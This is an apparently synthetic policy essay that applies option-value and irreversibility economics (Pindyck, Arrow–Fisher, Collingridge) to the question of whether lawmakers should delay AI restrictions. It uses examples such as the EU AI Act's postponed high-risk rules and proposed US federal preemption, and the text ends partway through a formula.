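# Option value arguments for delaying AI restrictions, and when they backfire

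## What it means to wait before restricting a technology

A legislature worried about a use of AI, such as software that edits the clothes out of photographs of real people, can ban it this year or reconsider in three years. If lawmakers act now, they may define the software badly, ban harmless tools too, and impose costs on firms over a problem that existing law could have handled. In three years they will know more, but they will also face more users, more copies of the software, and quite possibly an industry with its own lobbyists.

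The option value argument for delay is that when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming, waiting is valuable, even for people who expect to want a ban in the end. Suppose a legislature waits three years before deciding whether to ban a type of software. The argument only works if the legislature can still impose the ban then. If the software has spread too far, or too much money depends on it, the legislature can no longer act on what it has learned. An early ban can also limit later choices, by closing off uses and research that a later legislature would have wanted and cannot easily revive. The same problem arises for any restriction, meaning any binding limit on building, releasing or using a technology, from a ban on one use to a halt in development.

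### Four things called delay

"Delay" can mean four different acts. It helps to ask of each what happens if nobody does anything more.

The legislature may leave the bill in committee without deciding on it. Lawmakers then keep their legal power to pass a restriction, but nothing obliges them to return to the matter, so "look again in three years" may be a plan or a polite refusal.

Or it may decide now and set a later start date, in which case the restriction takes effect unless someone stops it. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), announced new dates that June: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According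 to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. So a start date can move, but somebody has to pass another law to move it. (On the clothes-removing software the EU did not wait. The same regulation bans it from December 2026.)

Announcing when a rule will start also changes behaviour before that date. In *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, Fagan and Khan model a government that announces the start date of a protective rule, and citizens who then choose how much to invest in precautions that make the rule work better. Citizens invest less when the date is further off. If a legislature has not decided, people have no date to prepare for.

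Deciding on a condition comes between these two. The European Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules should wait for technical standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. A trigger is a condition like this one, stated in advance and supposed to bring a restriction into force. Someone has to declare that the condition has been met, and if the Commission had never done so, the rules might never have started. To prevent that, the proposal also set latest possible start dates. The final law kept those dates and dropped the condition, as CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked.

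The last act is forbidding others to decide. In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call federal preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the bill applied to laws on AI development. To federal lawmakers, this can look like waiting, since a later Congress may still legislate, but a state that wanted to restrict AI development would have lost that choice for three years, whatever it learned in the meantime. The fight over such measures continues, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes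 a group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

Anyone who argues for delay on grounds of option value should say which kind of delay they mean. Passing no restriction for now keeps the choice open but does nothing to protect it. Passing a restriction that takes effect on a later date, or only if a specified condition is met, makes restriction the default but leaves time to reconsider. Preemption, which bars lower levels of government from passing their own restrictions, takes the choice away from them.

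### The regulator's option

The language of options comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A real option is the same kind of right applied to a costly practical step, which the holder can take later, when more is known.

Pindyck (1990) gives a small example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, which it cannot get back. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

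If the firm builds today, it can expect revenue with a present value of $1,100, for a gain of $300, so the usual textbook rule tells it to build. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth more, $386 today. Under that plan, the firm has a 50% chance of spending $800 next year and earning revenue worth $1,500 in today's money, and otherwise it spends nothing. Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until information arrives, compared with deciding now. Here it is $86. A firm that builds today "kills" its option, in Pindyck's word, and should count that loss as part of the cost of building.

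If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because waiting would lose more in the first year's revenue than it would save by avoiding a bad investment. Small steps are often not worth postponing for this reason. The case for waiting also depends on the firm being unable to recover its money. If it could sell the factory back after a year for the full $800, building now would be worth about $414, more than waiting.

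The case for waiting also requires that the opportunity last. Pindyck notes that it may not if a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. In the widget case, building now is better if there is a 23 percent chance that a rival will take the market during the year, or if the price of the factory will rise to $1,000 in that time.

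Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, applied the idea to legislation. They compare adopting a law to investing in a productive asset, because the resources used to make the law can't be recovered if the rule fails, its benefits are uncertain, and lawmakers can choose when to act. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the idea to AI regulators, who can act now or hold their authority in reserve. The regulator's option is the right, but not the obligation, to impose a restriction later.

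When a government exercises its option to restrict a technology, agencies need staff, firms rebuild or abandon products, and users lose whatever the technology would have done for them. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that later dates for the high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. That figure covers only administrative costs, not the loss of any useful systems that the rules would have discouraged. The government also gives up the chance to decide with better information, a loss that Pindyck's firm would have overlooked.

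The analogy with a firm has an important limit. Pindyck's firm learns next year's widget price whether or not it builds, but a legislature may learn more from a rule in operation than from waiting. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to allow for some learning of this kind. Where such learning is strong, acting early also produces information.

Unlike a patent, a regulator's option to restrict a technology seldom has a known expiry date. A higher authority can openly take the power away, as preemption would. The technology can also spread until inspectors have no realistic way to find it, or its makers and users can become strong enough to defeat any bill. In these last two cases, the legislature keeps its formal powers, but lawmakers are less likely to be able to adopt and enforce the restriction later if it proves necessary.

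### What is irreversible: the harm, the rule or the spread

Irreversibility is how hard it is to undo a step, or the harm or cost it causes. Both sides in disputes about timing appeal to it, often without saying what would be hard to undo.

The harm, the cost of a rule, or the spread of the technology may be irreversible. A faked nude photograph that has gone round a school cannot be recalled, and the victim may live with it for years. A firm that has redesigned its products to comply with a rule does not get the money back when lawmakers change their minds. Once thousands of people have the software on their own computers, a ban still reaches the companies that sell it but hardly affects the existing copies. Some of these may be reversible when others are not. For example, a company that removes one feature from an app can usually restore it in an afternoon, so the cost of a rule requiring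 the removal may be almost wholly reversible while the harm and the spread are not.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility that affect when a government should adopt a policy. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers to clean their smoke, the money is sunk, which is a reason to wait until it knows more about the damage. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act before more of them accumulate. Either can outweigh the other, and since governments can usually adopt a policy later, Pindyck asks when to adopt it, if ever. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis also treats both benefits and policy costs as possibly irreversible, and uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

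Pindyck's comparison does not treat the spread of the technology as a separate obstacle. In his two-period model, a government that waits can still adopt the policy later at the same cost. That simplification is fair for power stations, which stay where they are, but much less so for software that anyone can copy.

A technology's spread is often part of a wider process called lock-in, in which use, investment or political support makes a technology or a rule hard to reverse. One cause is that technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one requires changing many others. Another is that more people gain a stake in keeping the technology or rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes environmental regulators trying to control products that are already widely used, after groups with a stake in them have formed.

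Rules also become hard to remove. Firms that have paid to comply may prefer that newcomers pay too, and an agency has little reason to campaign for its own abolition. That persistence can be useful. The same article credits part of the good safety record of civil aviation and nuclear power to precaution built into equipment, procedures and training. Whether a lasting restriction does good or harm depends on whether it was right, and nobody can be sure of that when voting on it.

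### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the conflict between knowledge and control its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change its course but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge puts it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

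*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, the design and use of cars were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the trouble, the design and use of cars had become hard to change. Collingridge called the first difficulty the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

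People cite the Collingridge dilemma in support of early action, but it also gives a reason to wait. It doesn't specify how fast knowledge improves or how fast control weakens, and without those two rates policymakers can't use it to decide when to act. Waiting looks sensible if three years of use would reveal the main harms while a ban remained easy to enforce, but foolish if people would learn little in that time and the technology would spread to every computer.

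*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), illustrates the gap. It quotes the dilemma and then argues for regulating such weapons before anyone uses them in battle, ideally when a battle-ready version seems imminent. The recommendation is definite, but it depends on a further political claim that is not part of the dilemma, that states ignore distant threats and respond to near ones.

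A model that does yield a date shows how much one has to put in. In the simplest case that Fagan and Khan consider, a crisis may arrive at any time and grows more likely as time passes. A protective rule has a fixed cost K, and r is the interest rate. Write V for the value of what society keeps if the rule is in place when the crisis would strike, counting the chance that the rule averts it altogether. Without the rule society keeps nothing. Their condition for the best starting moment then amounts to

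h × (V − K) = r × K

where h is the chance, per unit of time, that the crisis arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. The right-hand side is the interest saved by putting off the cost a little longer. The left-hand side is the expected loss from being caught unprepared. Lawmakers should wait while the saving is larger and act when the two are equal. A higher h brings the date forward and a higher K pushes it back. Anyone who disagrees about h, K or V will disagree about the date, and for a new technology h is usually the number that people know least about.

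Collingridge thought prediction in a technology's early years was hopeless. Instead of proposing a date, he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers quote the dilemma but neglect this advice, which includes keeping several technical options open and preferring designs with low fixed costs. The advice applies to restrictions as much as to technologies. A narrow ban that expires unless lawmakers renew it is easier to correct than a permanent one, and a trial release to a few users is easier to correct than a release to everyone.

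Croy finds a serious weakness in the advice to stay flexible. Flexibility costs money, and how much of it is worth buying depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which nobody can know in the early years. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Every choice also closes some options and opens others, and deciding which to keep requires some ability to predict. If prediction really were impossible, the advice to stay flexible would have no basis.

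Croy denies that ignorance is ever so complete. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and the consequences of most technologies are partly foreseeable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar view from the record of regulation since the 1970s. Many new products did harm through familiar pollutants, so regulators understood the risk even when the product was new. Nuclear power's risks were harder to analyse, but they were easier to control because they were concentrated in a few plants run by competent organisations. The article's hard cases include "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", and general-purpose AI fits that description better than a reactor does. Software for undressing photographs is much closer to the easy cases, because the harm is familiar and lawmakers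 can describe the use they want to ban. The case for waiting can therefore be weak for one restriction on AI and strong for another, even in the same year and legislature.

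## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

Software changes in months, while legislation can take years. In a February 2025 essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Rinehart argues that this gap, known as the pacing problem, is often a reason for lawmakers to wait. People who want AI laws usually cite it as a reason to hurry. Rinehart's case for waiting is that a rule written in haste for each new invention is likely to be wrong, and that use of the technology will show where the problems are. For Rinehart, the total value of a regulation includes its immediate net benefit and its effect on regulators' freedom to choose later. A new rule reduces that freedom, so a rule whose immediate net benefit is barely positive is not yet worth adopting.

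On this view, existing law still applies to AI while legislators wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and the government can also protect consumers and recall products under its general powers. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (Rinehart, 2025) adds two cases in which federal agencies applied existing law to new software. The Justice Department won a case against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. If legislators find a gap, the argument goes, they should amend the existing law to cover it.

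Much of this law acts only after somebody has been hurt. That is tolerable if a court can compensate the victim, but useless if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Salib (2025) pointed out in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that no American state had a law aimed at AI catastrophes in June 2025. California and New York have since passed transparency laws for the developers of the most advanced systems. Rinehart would leave such speculative risks to the federal government, and adds that with existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which is good advice only if there is still time to act after detection.

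In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a broader case. He argues that inventors should be free by default to experiment and release new technologies without officials' approval, with problems "addressed later" if they appear. One reason is that a policy built around worst cases also prevents the best ones. Another is that people learn by trying things, and have usually found ways to adapt to new technologies. Thierer therefore sees waiting as useful to regulators, because people's use of the technology produces knowledge that regulators lack.

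Thierer allows exceptions, such as uranium and bazookas. In Thierer's view, precaution may make sense when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial. Many of the disputed AI risks partly fit both descriptions, because the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible but its probability and date are unknown. Thierer leaves the hard cases to benefit-cost analysis, which requires numerical estimates of that probability and date.

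### The five premises

Rinehart and Thierer run several claims together. The argument for waiting needs all of these:

1. *Useful information will arrive.* This is false if nobody is measuring the harm, or if AI changes so fast that each year's evidence describes systems that have gone out of use.
2. *It will arrive before grave irreversible harm.* This is false if the first clear evidence of the danger is the disaster itself.
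3. *A rule adopted now would be hard to undo.* This is false if lawmakers can easily repeal the rule and the people who bore its costs can recover most of them.
4. *The power to restrict will still be usable later.* This is false if the technology has spread beyond the reach of inspectors, or a higher authority has taken the power away.
5. *Whoever holds the power will use it when the evidence calls for it.* This is false if the legislature is deadlocked, has come to depend on the industry, or has lost interest.

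Waiting helps only if new information arrives in time to prevent the disaster. If the rule is easy to undo, lawmakers can adopt it now and correct it when they know more. The last two premises together determine *q*, the probability that lawmakers will adopt and enforce a restriction later if it proves necessary. If lawmakers keep the power to restrict AI with probability 0.8, and use it with probability 0.6 when they have it, then *q* is 0.48, and a legislature that waits for evidence will fail to act on bad news more than half the time.

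Rinehart's essay is mostly about the information gained by waiting and the danger of premature rules. It describes regulators who "hold their authority in reserve", as if that authority would last, and does not address how likely they are to use it.

Advocates of waiting do have a model in which Congress took some care to keep a way for regulators to intervene. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, praises a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight. The law barred federal regulators from setting safety rules to protect passengers, but it left them the power to license launches and investigate accidents, and it included a trigger that would lift the bar after a serious incident. ICLE credits the law with helping a new industry grow, and says regulators now have enough flight data to write evidence-based standards.

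But Congress has extended the bar. ICLE gives its end date as 2023. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), which offers the same law as a model for AI, gives 2028. The passengers, who must give informed consent, may need no more protection than they have. Still, by ICLE's account, the information is now available, and the regulator still may not use it.

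### Do early rules stick?

The premise that a rule would be hard to undo contains two claims. The political claim is that lawmakers will not repeal the rule once it is passed. The economic claim is that money and opportunities lost because of the rule may be gone even if lawmakers do repeal it. The recoverable share, φ, is the fraction of a restriction's losses that is regained if the restriction is lifted. If φ is near zero, a rule that lasts three years can be a larger mistake than a permanent rule that causes almost no losses.

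The reasoning behind the political claim is plausible, since firms that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it, and so may the agency that enforces it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" because inertia keeps even bad ones in place. A California fire-safety rule for furniture fabric became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms people understood only later. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) adds that agreement is often so hard to reach that institutions prefer to leave a settled rule alone, even when the evidence changes.

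ICLE gives an example from AI itself. A federal standard requires a car's brakes to work by foot control, which made sense when every car had a driver. In January 2018, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The agency took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 before getting an answer. The example also complicates Rinehart's advice to rely on existing law, because some existing law restricts AI by accident.

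These examples show that rules can outlast their reasons, but not how often they do, because writers looking for lasting rules will not pick the ones that disappeared. Some AI rules have been quickly repealed or delayed. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted 15 months before President Trump repealed it. The EU postponed its high-risk rules days before they were due to apply, and Colorado put off the start of its AI law to June 2026. Governments have also loosened early limits on biotechnology. But a president can cancel an order alone, and the EU and Colorado changed their dates before the duties applied, when fewer firms had finished paying to comply. An early rule is therefore easier to undo when one official can revoke it or when it has not yet taken effect than when it is a statute that has been in force for ten years.

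#### The Audio Home Recording Act

The standard example of an early rule that aged badly is the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law about tape recorders. In 1987 Sony had introduced Digital Audio Tape, which let ordinary buyers make perfect copies of recorded music. Record companies had mostly tolerated home taping because copies on older cassettes got worse with each generation, but now they feared for their sales. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes the bargain in the law. Manufacturers had to build in a lock that allowed copies of an original but no copies of those copies. They also paid 2 percent of each recorder's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, into a fund for musicians, record labels and publishers. In exchange, consumers could copy music for private use without fear of a lawsuit.

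The law covered devices made primarily for recording music. Digital Audio Tape never became popular with consumers. They soon copied music on computers, which the law did not cover, and could use blank data discs that were physically identical to the levied "music" discs but far cheaper. The record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, but a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the player either (Gonzalez, *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*). The royalty fund held over $5 million in 2000 and was empty by 2015.

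The Audio Home Recording Act is strong evidence that early rules miss their target, but rather weak evidence that they are hard to undo. Congress left the act in place, but most people avoided it because its definition of a recording device was narrow and personal computers were a widely available substitute. The remaining burden was legal risk. Project DISCO's *Resisting Expansion of the Audio Home Recording Act in AARC v. Denso* recounts a later suit in which technology associations and public interest groups had to argue against a reading of the act that would have put fees and copying controls on laptops and smartphones.

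It is also unclear whether Congress's mistake was acting too soon. According to Authors Alliance, any technologist in 1992 could have told lawmakers that digital music would not stay inside music equipment, since any computer can copy digital data. If so, the missing information already existed and Congress failed to ask for it. A few hearings with engineers might have done as much good as a five-year delay.

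#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a higher-stakes example. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that opposes strict AI rules for now but urges governments to prepare for them, Winter and Bullock (2026) write that excessive regulation made nuclear energy too expensive to compete. They believe that without it, cleaner air would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths. If they are right, very little of the loss can be recovered, because repealing the rules today would not bring back the people killed by coal smoke.

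Regulation's share of the blame for this loss is open to dispute. It depends on how much of the plants' expense came from safety rules rather than from interest on loans, design changes and weak demand for electricity. It also depends on what would have happened under looser rules. Precaution may deserve part of the credit for the industry's good safety record, and a second serious accident might have ended reactor construction more thoroughly than any regulator did.

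The nuclear case has a further weakness as an argument for delay. American regulators tightened many of their requirements during the 1970s, and again after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when commercial reactors had been running for two decades. Because regulators already had experience with the technology, these rules are better evidence that safety rules accumulate with experience. That would also happen to a government that waited.

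Winter and Bullock themselves accept only part of the libertarian lesson. They argue that no sensible person would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, but that it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for such weapons before anyone was developing them.

A legislature that is too slow, divided or beholden to repeal a bad rule is likely to have the same trouble passing a good one when the evidence comes in. Anyone who argues for waiting because rules are hard to undo must therefore explain why the same legislature would act promptly later. A disaster might prompt it to act in a way that a badly drafted statute does not, but the restriction would then come after the disaster, and the argument for waiting requires the information to come first.

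### What waiting costs the firms

Firms bear part of the cost of the regulator's option to wait. Rinehart concedes that the option "shows up on their ledgers as regulatory uncertainty" and suggests that this is one reason Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. One known rule is cheaper for Meta than a succession of state bills and court cases.

Pindyck's widget factory shows why uncertainty about a future rule can delay investment. The firm in that example held off building because next year's price might be high or low. An AI company facing an undecided restriction has the same reason to postpone a product that it couldn't sell if the restriction passed. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that the mere prospect of rules can discourage innovation. That discouragement affects useful and dangerous projects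 alike.

Relying on courts does not remove the uncertainty, because a firm may find out what its duties were only when somebody sues. Dickinson and Frazier prefer judge-made law to new statutes because judges can fit old principles to new facts, but they admit that courts are "slow, and sometimes inconsistent".

Lawmakers could reassure firms by promising to pass no new rules for several years. Thierer's "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules would do this while leaving existing law in force. It was one of the ideas behind the 2025 proposal to bar state AI laws. But the promise reassures investors only as far as they believe lawmakers will keep it, and a legislature that can't act gives up its option to regulate for as long as the promise lasts. A moratorium therefore can't provide both its full benefit for investors and the full option value of waiting.

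### The same argument for not deploying

Option value can be a reason to restrict now rather than wait, as it is in the classic environmental case. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) retells an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve the forest, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't get the forest back once it has been logged. When the costs and benefits are uncertain and better information is on the way, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the forest standing. Fisher concludes more generally that the option value belongs to whichever alternative is reversible.

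A company deciding whether to publish the files that let anyone run its newest AI model is in much the same position. It can hold them back for a year and publish them later, but once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies. All five premises have counterparts here. The company must learn more about the model's dangers, and must do so before the losses from waiting grow too large. Publication must be hard to undo. The company must still be able to publish later, and must be willing to do so if the evidence is reassuring.

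Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies the reasoning to governments too. He proposes that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should "purchase" an option to prevent it later, which may mean taking a precaution now. Judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein discusses, defends modest early cuts in greenhouse gases this way, because they would make it cheaper to stop or slow global warming later. For AI, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, advises policymakers to err on the side of caution because the potential harm is "near-existential". But it also treats the regulatory framework as an investment that gives a government options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it.

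This advice answers the case for waiting only if rules are not sticky, or if governments can keep them from becoming so. Gibson and Tang want officials to monitor how regulation works and to reopen decisions when new evidence appears. If officials do this, an early restriction reduces flexibility much less than Rinehart fears, but if they don't follow through, the cautious first version may last for decades.

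Salib applies the same logic to the opponents of state AI laws, who wanted Congress to bar such laws before a patchwork of conflicting rules could develop. Salib replies that Congress could still override a patchwork if one did develop. On this reasoning, the federal ban was itself premature, and Congress should have waited to learn more.

Which of the two versions of the argument is stronger depends on the case. The land where Pindyck's firm would build its factory stays the same while the firm waits, but companies keep releasing products while a regulator waits, and those releases may be irreversible. This favours the argument for holding back. However, holding back also does irreversible harm. If a company withholds a good diagnostic tool for a year, a patient whom the tool would have saved may die in that time. Withholding a product also yields less evidence about how people will use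 it, and a rival may release something similar anyway.

Sunstein objects to Posner on these grounds. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, as Pindyck also points out, and switching to nuclear energy brings irreversible risks of its own, so there are usually "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Sunstein argues that waiting to learn makes sense only if little is lost by delaying the precaution. Sunstein thinks climate change fails this test, but bases that conclusion on a comparison of the likely losses on each side, not on irreversibility alone.

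Some losses do not fit this comparison easily. Sunstein observes that people who mourn an extinct species mean that it was unique and different in kind from the money saved by letting it die out, not only that it would be expensive to replace. Option value puts a price on flexibility, so it can leave out part of what people mean when they call a loss irreversible.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

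Option value is easily confused with the precautionary principle, which comes in several strengths. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, quotes a weak form from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This permits early action but does not specify when to take it. The strong form requires regulation until the people who create a risk prove that their activity is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form because it forbids both strict regulation and inaction, since each creates risks and nobody can prove either safe.

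Option value differs from a burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The strong precautionary principle puts the burden on the inventor, and Thierer puts it on whoever wants to restrict the invention. Either rule gives an answer even if no new information will ever arrive. Option value exists only when new information might arrive, and it can favor either side. An advocate has to estimate how large it is.

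A small example shows how the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose a technology has a 2 percent chance of causing irreversible damage worth 1,000. A light precaution today costs 5 and makes it possible to prevent the damage for a further 100 if tests later reveal the danger. Without the precaution, prevention will be impossible. The expected cost is 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 with the precaution and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 without it. The precaution is therefore worth taking, even though it will prove unnecessary 98 times in 100. A legislature that restricts only when harm is "highly probable", as Thierer's list suggests, would reject it. If the chance of damage is 0.5 percent, the expected cost is 5.5 with the precaution and 5 without it, so the legislature should leave the technology alone. A strong precautionary principle would require the precaution in both cases.

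Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, so that its defenders have to show that it works. These clauses would weaken the premise that an early rule is hard to undo, and a large part of the case for waiting depends on that premise. But Dickinson and Frazier do not expect legislators to write many of them, because voters reward visible action more than the patient work of revising it.

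## A worked model of acting now or later

Two papers from 1974 quantified the value lost by deciding too early. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed the choice between preserving land and developing it irreversibly. Sunstein's redwood example comes from this paper. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

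Suppose developed land will be worth 100 next year. Preserved land will be worth 150 or 30, with equal probability, and the planner will learn which before next year's decision. A planner who had to settle next year's use today would compare 100 with the average of 90, and develop. A planner who can wait will keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 150 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 125 on average. The difference of 25 is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning before making an irreversible decision. With D for the value of the developed land and V for the uncertain value of the forest, it equals

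E[max(D, V)] − max(D, E[V])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The profit from developing a year early has to exceed 25 before it justifies losing the forest.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this quantity is never negative and has the same mathematical form as the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment, such as Pindyck's widget factory. He calls it option value. The "quasi" in "quasi-option value" distinguishes it from an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk. The planner in the example gains by waiting despite caring only about averages.

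Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases would generally involve "some restriction of the activity". More generally, somebody who expects better information later should commit to less today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger tested this on experimental subjects and found strong support.

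### Pindyck's two-period model

Preserving a forest for a year commits nobody to anything, but most restrictions make firms spend money they can't recover. Pindyck's 2001 model of an emissions policy therefore includes both this spending, which comes from acting, and the irreversible environmental damage that comes from waiting.

In the model, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the damage will change to $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability, and stay there. A policy that ends all emissions costs $2.0 billion, which nobody can recover. The government discounts future money at 4 percent a year.

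The policy avoids expected damage with a present value of

300,000 × $20 ÷ (0.04 × 0.06) = $2.5 billion

The 0.06 is the discount rate plus the decay rate, because both reduce the present value of the damage a ton does in later years. Dividing by 0.04 adds up the emissions of all future years. Acting now beats never acting by $0.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the policy.

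The government can also wait ten years to learn how large the damage is. If it is $30 a ton, the policy avoids $3.75 billion of further damage for $2.0 billion, a net gain of $1.75 billion. If it is $10 a ton, the policy avoids only $1.25 billion, less than it costs, so the government does not adopt it. A dollar in ten years is worth 67 cents today, so a 50% chance of gaining $1.75 billion then has a present value of about $0.587 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $0.087 billion more than acting now.

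The margin is thin because waiting leaves the government better off only if damage proves low. In that case it saves $2.0 billion and suffers $1.36 billion of damage that the policy would have prevented, a net gain of $0.64 billion. If damage proves high, paying for the policy ten years late saves $0.66 billion in interest, but the pollution from those ten years causes $1.13 billion of damage, because what is left of it now does $30 of damage a ton. The government is $0.47 billion worse off than if it had acted at once.

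A small change in how long the damage lasts reverses the result. If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, acting now is worth $1.0 billion and waiting is worth $0.838 billion, a difference of $0.162 billion. The sunk cost of the policy is unchanged, but each ton emitted during the delay does harm for longer.

The value of waiting also depends on how soon the answer arrives. With Pindyck's original figures, waiting is better than acting now by $0.28 billion if the answer takes three years, but it stops being worthwhile if the answer takes more than about 14 years.

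Pindyck also solves a harder version in which the government can act at any time and uncertainty about the damage never ends. With his central values, the government should wait until the policy's expected benefits exceed twice its cost. This supports waiting much more strongly than the $0.087 billion figure does, but it also assumes that the government can always act later.

Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, read the earlier literature as concluding that governments that ignore both irreversibilities will control pollution too strictly. In their own calibrated model, such a government may instead allow too much pollution. The result depends on the cost of the policy. An economy that can count on a cheap clean-up later can pollute more today, but if the clean-up will be expensive, the lasting damage matters more and the economy should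 pollute less from the start.

### The good news principle

Pindyck next makes future damage more uncertain without changing its average. Damage will now move to either $0 or $40 a ton, which raises the advantage of waiting from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. If the pollutant also decays at the slower rate, waiting is still better, by $0.341 billion.

In the model, a worse worst case does not make the government act sooner. A government that learns of high damage adopts the policy in year ten, and one that acted at the start already has it, so neither allows new emissions after that, however much damage they would have done. The pollution left over from the delay does more harm than before if the news is bad, but less if it is good, and its average cost is unchanged. The decision changes because of what happens after good news, when a government that waited lets the factories keep emitting.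 Those emissions do no harm at $0 a ton, whereas at $10 they did, so a government that spent $2.0 billion early has more to regret. Pindyck calls this the good news principle, after a "bad news principle" that the economist Ben Bernanke had found for firms' investments.

The principle holds average damage fixed, so a worse worst case always comes with a better best case. People who worry about AI disasters usually have in mind a worse worst case without a better best case. If the low figure stays at $10 while the high one rises to $50, average damage rises to $30 a ton. If damage today is also $30, as the model would require, acting now is worth about $0.33 billion more than waiting. Advocates of waiting therefore can't use the principle to dismiss a newly discovered danger, since such a discovery usually changes the average too.

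### Adding the chance of acting later

In Pindyck's model, the government never loses its power to adopt the policy. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites a warning from earlier research that a choice made in stages is not always a real option, because the holder needs a credible right to act at the later stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that governments' opportunity to set up effective rules may not last.

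The chance of acting later, q, is not part of Pindyck's model, and the calculations with it below are an extension of his. Suppose that a government that waits keeps the ability to adopt the policy with probability q, and otherwise never adopts it. Compared with acting now, waiting then gains, in billions of dollars,

q × 0.087 − (1 − q) × 0.5

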